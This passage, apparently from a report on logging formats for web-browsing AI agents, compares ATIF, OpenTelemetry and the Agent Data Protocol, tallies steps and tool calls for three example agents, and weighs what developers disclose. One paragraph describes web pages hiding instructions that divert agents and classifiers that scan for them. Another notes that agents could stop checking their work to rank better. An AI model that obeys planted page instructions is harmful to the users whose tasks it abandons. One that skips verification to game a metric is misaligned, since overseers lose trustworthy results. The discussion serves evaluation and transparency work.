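    {"tool_call_id": "c1", "function_name": "click",
     "arguments": {"target": "origin field"}}
  ],
  "observation": {"results": [
    {"source_call_id": "c1", "content": "Field selected."}
  ]}
}
```

Agent B's first model call covers the whole form, so its step 2 contains seven tool calls:

```json
{
  "step_id": 2,
  "source": "agent",
  "message": "Filling in the search form.",
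  "llm_call_count": 1,
  "tool_calls": [
    {"tool_call_id": "c1", "function_name": "click",
     "arguments": {"target": "origin field"}},
    {"tool_call_id": "c2", "function_name": "type",
     "arguments": {"text": "Boston"}},
    {"tool_call_id": "c3", "function_name": "click",
     "arguments": {"target": "suggested origin airport"}},
    {"tool_call_id": "c4", "function_name": "click",
     "arguments": {"target": "destination field"}},
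    {"tool_call_id": "c5", "function_name": "type",
     "arguments": {"text": "Chicago"}},
    {"tool_call_id": "c6", "function_name": "click",
     "arguments": {"target": "suggested destination airport"}},
    {"tool_call_id": "c7", "function_name": "click",
     "arguments": {"target": "date"}}
  ],
  "observation": {"results": [
    {"source_call_id": "c7", "content": "Form complete."}
  ]}
}
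```

Agent A needs nine more steps like its first. Agent B needs two more steps, one with two tool calls and one with a single call.

Both files are valid under the published rules. Each has the required fields and step numbers in order, and every result refers to an existing tool call. The rules don't limit the number of tool calls in a step. Go describes an agent's step as "a complete agent turn", which fits both files because each step is one reply from the model.

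Agent C's single line would be valid too, because tool calls are optional and a step's message can simply read "Searched for nonstop flights and sorted them by price." A shared format would let one program open all three files, but it wouldn't make their steps the same size. The agents would still have ten steps, three steps and one step.

A researcher can still recover some counts. For example, adding up the tool calls in agent B's three steps gives ten, the same as for agent A.

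| Count | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All steps, including the user's request | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Agent's steps | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Tool calls | 10 | 10 | none recorded |
| Model calls, if the file gives them | 10 | 3 | unknown |
| Key presses | not recorded | not recorded | not recorded |

The number of tool calls can differ from the number of browser actions, because a call that runs a script may perform several actions or none. A result also has no standard field for success or failure, so a reader has to look for an error message in its content.

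Recording the number of model calls is optional, and files older than version 1.7 have no standard field for it. Counting the agent's steps instead is unreliable because a step does not always correspond to one model call. Arize's *Import ATIF Trajectories* explains that a step can involve zero model calls when ordinary code issued the tool calls.

When the `raw_content` setting is on, Harbor's Terminus-2 agent stores each model reply as unparsed text, which is useful for training. The commands are then inside the message, so a script that looked only in the tool-call field would miss them.

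Exporters also differ in what they record as a step. According to NVIDIA's *Module atif*, the company's NeMo Relay software writes a user step at the start of each model call and an agent step at the end. Agent A's run would therefore have 20 steps instead of the 11 in the file above, and agent B's would have six instead of four. Step totals for two identical runs could differ nearly twofold if one file came from NeMo Relay and the other recorded the user's request only once.

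### Who writes and reads ATIF

Harbor lists six agents that produce ATIF automatically: Terminus-2, OpenHands, Mini-SWE-Agent, Gemini CLI, Claude Code and Codex. These are mainly programming and command-line agents, so the format has been used less with the screenshots and clicks that are common in web agents' logs. For OpenHands, Harbor converts the agent's own event files after the run and calculates the cost of each step from running totals.

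NVIDIA uses ATIF in several products. Its NeMo Agent Toolkit relaxes the specification in places and notes this in the relevant files. The toolkit also adds an `ancestry` entry to each step it converts, which identifies the function that produced the step and can identify its parent function. The files remain valid because this entry goes in `extra`, a field that ATIF reserves for additional data.

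NeMo Relay also has a more detailed format for events, which NVIDIA's *Agent Trajectory Observability Format (ATOF) Core Specification* says is intended for lossless replay. Users can convert these events to ATIF, but NVIDIA notes that the step messages can lack images, conversation history and system instructions that were in the full requests to the model. Developers can leave the full requests out to make files smaller, but a web agent's file could then lack the screenshots on which the model based its actions.

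Dynamo, another NVIDIA product, serves models to applications. It doesn't write ATIF, but NVIDIA's *Agent Context* describes how Dynamo's records of request times and token counts use the same identifiers as ATIF logs, so researchers can join the two. If an agent's model runs on Dynamo, these records could supply a count of model calls that the agent's log lacks.

The programs that read ATIF support different parts of it. Docent, Transluce's tool for examining agents' runs, rejects files with images, continued runs or references to sub-agents. This is safer than dropping them silently, but a web agent's log with embedded screenshots can't be imported unchanged. The Go package accepts images but not audio, and it defines the fields without checking most of the rules. A Rust package, described in docs.rs' *Module atif*, implements version 1.4, which didn't support images.

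Arize, which makes the analysis tool Phoenix, announced support for ATIF version 1.7 in May 2026. The example in Arize's *Session Trace Feedback and ATIF v1.7 Support* (2026) uses `role` for a step's source and `content` for its message, and it omits step numbers and the agent's name and version. Harbor's validator should reject such a file, so either Phoenix accepts looser input or the example is wrong. The independent Python package *atif*, available on PyPI, implements version 1.8 and enforces rules much like Harbor's.

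Information can also be lost when one agent continues a conversation from another agent's log. Harbor can load an ATIF file into a different agent for this purpose, but warns that the conversion may omit system messages, non-text content and details specific to the first agent. Only an agent's native log restores its session without loss, so researchers who have both the ATIF file and the native log should keep both.

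### OpenTelemetry and the Agent Data Protocol

OpenTelemetry is a widely used set of standards for recording what software does while it runs. Its basic record is a span, which represents an operation with a start and an end and can contain other spans. Its conventions for generative AI give common names to the spans that models and agents produce. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers creating an agent, invoking an agent or a workflow, and executing a tool. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers the span for a single call to a model.

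This separation works better for comparisons than ATIF's steps. If the scaffolds recorded every operation, the flight search would produce ten tool spans for each agent, plus ten model spans for agent A and three for agent B. Nobody would have to decide whether a model call or a tool call counts as a step. The spans also show how long each operation took, whereas a standard ATIF step has only one timestamp. However, a whole script would still be one tool span, and adding up nested spans can count the same cost twice, as happened on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard.

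Researchers can convert between the two formats to some extent. Arize's Phoenix turns ATIF's flat list of steps into nested spans compatible with OpenTelemetry, with separate spans for the model and its tools. Each model span contains the whole conversation up to that point, so after about 16 turns with many tool calls, the text can exceed OpenTelemetry's size limits and be partly cut off, and web tasks often take more turns than that.

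OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are still changing. Greptime (2026) lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the field that identifies the model's provider, an event for evaluation results, and a count of reasoning tokens. The conventions still had "Development" status in May 2026, and TrueFoundry gives the same status for the repository that now holds them. Software written for version 1.36 or earlier is not supposed to switch to newer conventions by default, so two current traces may use different names for the same information.

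The *Agent Data Protocol* converts existing collections of agent trajectories into one format for training models. *Agent Data Protocol* (2025) reports that models trained on the converted data improved on WebArena and on tests of programming, research and tool use. This is good evidence that the converted logs are useful for training, but not that their step counts are comparable, because a model can learn from logs whose steps differ in size. The conversion also can't restore information that the original logs lacked.

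| | ATIF | OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI | Agent Data Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | store and exchange complete runs | monitor software as it runs | combine datasets for training |
| Unit recorded | a message or an agent's turn | a timed operation | behaviour converted from another dataset |
| Screenshots | optional since version 1.6 | format for images and other media since version 1.38 | at most those in the source dataset |
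| Reasoning | optional text field | token count since version 1.41 | at most what the source dataset has |
| Provenance | system, user or agent | type of operation and the one that contains it | at most what the source dataset records |
| Status in late 2026 | version 1.8 | in development at the latest report | published in October 2025 |

### Fields that a comparison needs

None of the three formats was designed for comparing web agents. The following list of what such a comparison would need is a synthesis, not part of any published standard. The last column shows the entries for agent B.

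| Field | Content | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Step unit | what one step covers: an action, a model call or a summary | model call |
| Browser actions | number requested and number carried out in each step, or "unknown" | 7, 2 and 1, all carried out |
| Screenshot timing | the actions before and after each image | second image: after action 7, before action 8 |
| Writer | the component that produced each entry: model, scaffold, user or grader | model for the tool calls, scaffold for the results |

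The step unit needs to appear only once per file if every step uses it. With this field, agent C's file would record that its one step is a summary and that the number of browser actions is unknown. A program could then leave C out of a ranking by number of actions instead of placing it first.

To count browser actions, a reasonable definition is needed, such as any operation that the browser driver carries out, including clicking, scrolling and filling in a field. The driver can count these operations even when a script runs them in a loop, but it can't count clicks that JavaScript triggers within the page. Scaffolds that allow such clicks should therefore report the count as incomplete. The definition would also have to specify whether waits and screenshots count.

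Screenshot timing needs its own field because ATIF records only an image's file type and location. Attaching the image to a tool call's result suggests that it shows the page after that call, but the result doesn't have to name the call. When a step contains seven calls and one image, a judge needs to know which of the calls came before the image was taken.

The writer needs a finer label than ATIF's three sources. An agent's step contains both the model's request and the software's reply, so the label should go on each tool call and each result. It also needs a value for the grader, because some of TAU-bench's logs mixed the grader's actions with the agent's. According to Transluce's description of Harbor's output, Harbor keeps the agent's and the grader's files in separate folders, which is a partial safeguard.

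Developers could add all four fields to ATIF today through `extra`, as NVIDIA did with `ancestry`. The files would stay valid, but other programs would ignore the new fields unless their developers agreed on names and meanings. A validator could then run simple checks, such as whether the number of actions carried out exceeds the number requested, but it couldn't detect a scaffold that reported both numbers wrongly.

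### Whether a standard would last

A strict standard might soon be out of date. ATIF had no place for images until version 1.6, and Browser Use alone has changed its step from a short list of actions to a block of Python. A standard that defined a step as one click would have fitted neither. More detail also isn't always better. According to Greptime, long conversations were hard to search when OpenTelemetry recorded a separate event for every message.

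Detailed logs are also a burden because developers have to write and maintain the code that produces them, and screenshots and full model requests take up space. In July 2026, Letta (2026) introduced a more compact format for agents that read their own past sessions. Letta argued that formats such as ATIF are meant for full replay and benchmarking and carry more metadata than those agents need.

The usual approach is to require a small core of fields and leave the rest optional. ATIF's history mostly supports this. ATIF added images, audio and model-call counts as optional features, and version 1.8 requires few fields for a simple text log. The change to sub-agent references is an exception, but it affected a feature that many files don't use. The four fields for comparing web agents would also be easy to record, because the scaffold already receives the model's requests, passes them to the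 driver and saves the screenshots.

Optional fields are not enough for the counts, however. ATIF has a field for the number of model calls, but a file that leaves it empty is still valid. The core would have to require the step unit and the number of browser actions, while allowing "unknown" for software that can't count them. Screenshots, reasoning and page structure could stay optional, since they take the most space and some developers withhold them. Adoption would still be voluntary unless a leaderboard made it a condition of entry or a law required developers to keep such records.

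## What developers disclose and what they could be asked for

A shared format is useful only if researchers can get the logs, and that depends mainly on who runs the browser. Researchers who build an agent on a developer's API (the interface through which other software uses a model) usually run the browser themselves and can save almost everything, but those who test a finished product get only what the developer chooses to show.

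With Anthropic's browser tool, for example, the customer's application carries out every action, and Anthropic receives a page only when the application sends back its text or a screenshot. The customer therefore has the actions, the pages and the time each action took, regardless of what Anthropic publishes. OpenAI's computer tool and the one in Google's *Computer use* divide the work the same way.

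### What users, customers and researchers can see

The table covers three developers' APIs and two products. "Not found" means the developer's documentation had no clear information about a field, so the field may still exist.

| Who is looking at what | Actions | Screenshots | Reasoning | Timing | Date of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer of Anthropic's API | every request | customer takes them | summary, hidden by default on newer models | customer can measure it | October and November 2026 |
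| Customer of OpenAI's API, own browser | every request or script | customer takes them | summary on request | customer can measure it | November 2026 |
| Customer of OpenAI's hosted agents | tool calls | not found | not found | live events | October 2026 |
| Customer of Google's API | every request | customer takes them | stated intent with each action (Gemini 3.x models) | customer can measure it | undated |
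| User of Claude in Chrome | user can watch; export not found | not found | not found | not found | November 2026 |
| User of ChatGPT's agent | not shown | one per step | a written thought per step | not found | 2025 |
| Researcher, for other people's runs of any of these | not found | not found | not found | not found | as above |

The row for ChatGPT's agent comes from the study of office work by Wang, Shao and colleagues, who had to guess its actions from its thoughts. Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent, displayed descriptions of its actions but no thoughts. Although OpenAI made both agents, a researcher comparing them from their screens would have found no text field in common.

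OpenAI's hosted agents show that a developer can run an agent on its own systems and still give customers a detailed log. According to OpenAI's *Observability and usage*, customers can follow a session as it happens, retrieve its saved items later and export its traces in OpenTelemetry's format. Each command belongs to a turn that identifies whether the main agent or a sub-agent ran it, which is part of the provenance that many logs lack.

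The exported record still has gaps. OpenAI doesn't report whether it cut a command's output short, so if an agent printed a list of prices, a reader can't tell whether the last price in the log was the last one on the page. Token counts can be missing at first and change later. OpenAI warns that a missing count doesn't mean zero, but a careless script could treat it as zero and understate the agent's cost.

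Users of finished products get less. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* describes a browser extension whose users can watch the agent work and find most sessions in their history afterwards. It doesn't mention a way to export the agent's actions. The older version of the extension can record a person's own steps so that Claude can repeat them, which suggests that difficulty recording browser actions isn't what prevents an export.

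Researchers could install their own recorder in Chrome, but such a recorder may soon capture fewer runs. Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* introduces a browser inside the company's desktop app. This browser is the default for people who don't already use the extension, and it isn't clear whether researchers can add a recorder to it.

### Summaries in place of reasoning

Reasoning is the main field that Anthropic and OpenAI withhold even from paying API customers. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw text. A second model writes a summary, and the customer chooses whether to receive it. Claude Opus 4.6 includes the summary by default, while Opus 4.7 and later models leave the field empty. Anthropic says the main benefit of leaving it empty is that the answer starts to arrive sooner.

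If a researcher runs an agent on Opus 4.6 with thinking turned on, then switches to Opus 4.7 and changes nothing else, the reasoning text disappears from the log, though the model still reasons. A careful reader could notice this, because the log keeps an empty block wherever the model reasoned. But a judge that expects text might find less evidence for the newer model.

OpenAI returns a summary of a model's reasoning only if the customer asks for one, and may first require the customer's organisation to verify itself. Its computer-use model offers a concise summary, while o4-mini offers a detailed one. If an LLM judge reads the reasoning, part of the difference in its verdicts could come from the models that wrote the summaries.

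Some of Anthropic's models also write progress updates between tool calls, telling the user what the agent has found and will do next. If the customer asks for summaries, the updates arrive in the same kind of block as the reasoning, and nothing distinguishes the two. Counting the blocks would therefore be a poor measure of how often an agent stopped to think, because the count would include the updates, which the model can skip and writes less often in long chains of tool calls. Anthropic offers a separate setting, still in beta, that returns only the updates.

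Researchers can still measure how much a model reasons, since OpenAI reports the exact number of reasoning tokens and Anthropic charges for the full reasoning, not the summary. But researchers can't easily recover the reasoning itself by asking the model for it. Several recent Claude models may refuse a request to write out their internal reasoning in the reply, so a scaffold that asks for the model's thoughts at every step could cause refusals that look like browsing failures. Asking for a short update for the user is less likely to cause such refusals.

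These limits are set by policy, and the policies have changed. When Anthropic introduced extended thinking, it showed the raw text. One reason it gave was trust, because people could check an answer more easily if they saw how Claude had reached it. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, while Claude 4 models return summaries. Xue and colleagues could therefore have logged Claude 3.7's full reasoning, but they turned thinking off. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to return the raw reasoning of that model, which anyone can download and run, and notes that OpenAI's hosted models won't offer this for now.

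The missing reasoning would help explain an agent's choices, but it matters less for comparing browser actions, since counting clicks doesn't require it. The intent that Google's newer models attach to each action might also help explain a model's choices, though it too is only the model's own account.

### Whether the reasons cover action records

Developers protect their models' reasoning partly to stop competitors from copying the models through distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. Reasoning is especially useful for this because it shows how the model reached its answer. OpenAI removes stored reasoning from a conversation if the customer switches to a different model family, a less capable model or another organisation's account, and describes this as one of its safeguards against distillation.

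The safeguard can affect an agent's behaviour. From GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI also removes reasoning if the scaffold has edited an earlier part of the conversation. A web scaffold might make such an edit to save space, such as replacing an old screenshot with a short note. The model then continues without the reasoning that came after that screenshot, and it may act differently from the same model in a scaffold that left the history unedited. Researchers should log the `input_transformations` field in OpenAI's response, which gives the reason for each removal.

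None of this applies to actions, which the same customers receive in full. OpenAI therefore doesn't seem to consider an API agent's clicks and typing too valuable to reveal.

Developers could reasonably object that publishing action records would help competitors, since results from the Agent Data Protocol suggest that such records are useful for training models. A public archive of millions of successful runs could save a competitor a lot of work, but a few hundred benchmark runs would save very little. By the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's figures, a complete run of Online-Mind2Web can cost under $200, so any competitor could afford to record that many runs through the API. The objection is stronger for a product whose model or scaffold isn't available through an API.

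Anthropic also writes that summaries keep the benefits of thinking "while preventing misuse", and OpenAI writes in *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* that it summarises reasoning "for safety". Both phrases could cover copying. They could also mean that raw reasoning sometimes contains dangerous details that the model leaves out of its answer. That would be a good reason to withhold the reasoning, but not to withhold a list of clicks on a travel site, which contains no such details.

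Security is a better argument for withholding some action records. Web pages can contain hidden instructions meant to divert an agent from its task. Anthropic has classifiers that scan screenshots for such instructions and prompt the model to check whether they came from the user. A log of an attack that got past the classifiers would help other attackers. This justifies withholding runs in which an attack succeeded, at least until the developer has fixed the weakness. It doesn't justify withholding ordinary runs, because attackers can set up their own page and watch what the agent does there.

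Privacy is the strongest reason not to publish the logs of real users, though neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives it as a reason for summarising reasoning. Typed text may include an address or a medical complaint, and a screenshot may show someone's inbox. OpenAI tells developers to keep passwords out of page text and screenshots, and treats typing sensitive information into a form as sending it to someone. Claude in Chrome can have a password manager fill in a login so that the model never receives the password, but the rest of the page would still contain private information.

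Benchmark runs with test accounts and invented customers raise few of these problems. Privacy is also no reason to refuse people the logs of their own runs. For other people's runs, a developer could remove the private fields and keep the rest. In the flight search, "type 'Boston'" would become "type", and the address of the results page, which might contain both cities and the date, would become "travel site".

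The reduced log would still show that agent B took ten actions in three model calls, which is enough for most measures of efficiency. But a reader couldn't tell whether the agent typed the right city, and a judge couldn't decide whether it succeeded. The log could also still identify someone if it recorded the exact time of each visit to an unusual site. When logs come from real users, developers should probably publish only averages over many runs.

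### Requests that would produce comparable logs

Better documentation is the easiest thing to ask for, and it would fill some gaps. When a customer uses Anthropic's computer tool, the API adds its own instructions to the customer's prompt. Anthropic publishes the opening of these instructions and describes the rest as similar to its general prompt for tools, so even a customer who saves every request lacks part of what the model read. Anthropic could fix this by publishing the exact text with a version number.

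However, even perfect documentation can't replace logs, because it gives researchers no recorded actions to count. Anthropic's list of browser tools, for example, doesn't show which ones an agent used to find a flight or how often.

Developers could more usefully be asked to add an export button to their products. Agent C's user sees one line, but software in the product carried out all ten actions. Its developer could write these to a file without any extra output from the model. If the file also gave the step unit and the number of browser actions, agent C could be compared with A and B. The developer would have to build the export and keep it working as the product changed. OpenAI already provides such an export to customers of its hosted agents, so the work is evidently manageable for a large company.

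Researchers could also ask for logs whenever a developer publishes a benchmark score. Complete logs of OpenAI's WebVoyager runs, for example, would show which tasks OpenAI left out and let others regrade the rest. This might explain why Akkil and colleagues measured a much lower score for Operator. The request should cover every attempt, including failures and repeats, because releasing only the best run would make an agent look more reliable than it is.

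A developer has little reason to publish its logs if its competitors don't. Its failures would be public while theirs stayed hidden, and readers might wrongly conclude that its agent performs worse. A leaderboard can solve this by requiring logs from every entrant. WebArena's public leaderboard is a partial precedent, since Qian and colleagues got some of their logs from it. The leaderboard should also specify what the logs must contain, or researchers will still have to convert them to a common format.

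Published counts could also change how developers design agents. If rankings used the number of model calls, developers could improve their position by putting more actions into each call. This could save time, but it would be harmful if the agent stopped checking its work. Publishing calls, actions and success rates together would make this change easier to notice.

Researchers would also need to check the exports, because a developer that writes its own log might leave things out by mistake or on purpose. They could send the product to a test site like the ones in WebStep or *FP-Agent*, then compare the site's record with the export. If the site registered clicks on eight elements and the export listed five, the export would be incomplete. The check would have to allow for actions that leave no trace on the site, such as taking a screenshot, and for scripts that change several fields at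 once.

### Fuller access for some evaluators

Developers have different reasons for withholding different fields and runs, so they could give different people access to different parts of the log. The division below is based on those reasons and isn't any developer's current policy.

| Who | What they would receive | What they could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The public | complete action records and screenshots of benchmark runs; averages for real users | compare efficiency, grade benchmark runs again |
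| The person who ran the agent | the complete log of that run, with summarised reasoning | check the result, share the log with researchers |
| Vetted evaluators | raw reasoning, runs in which attacks succeeded, real users' runs with their consent | check summaries and exports against the full record |

OpenAI already uses a simple form of tiered access when it asks organisations to verify themselves before they receive summaries. The public tier would be enough for most comparisons of browser actions. Evaluators with fuller access would mainly check whether the public records can be trusted.

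A researcher's saved log may already contain the model's complete reasoning in a form that only the developer can read. Each thinking block that Anthropic returns includes an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, even if the readable part is empty. When the customer sends the block back, Anthropic's servers decrypt it so that the model can continue. OpenAI also returns encrypted reasoning to customers who don't store their conversations with the company.

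In principle, a developer could decrypt selected runs for an evaluator who had agreed not to publish the text or train on it. The researcher who owned the log would have to consent, and the developer would need to have kept the means to decrypt it. Nobody would have to run the agent again, which is useful for live websites because their pages may have changed. The evaluator could then check how often a summary omits something important, such as the agent's admission that it had guessed the date.

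An evaluator who picks runs at random can estimate how often such omissions occur. If ten of 100 runs contain one, the rate is about 10%, with a margin of error of six percentage points either way. If the developer picks the runs, the result applies only to those runs. The evaluator should also be free to publish the counts, the selection method and the agent's version, none of which reveals the reasoning.

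Readers would still have to trust the evaluator's results, since they couldn't examine the logs themselves. A second evaluator with the same access could repeat part of the work. For a plain count of browser actions, publishing the records for anyone to check would be simpler.
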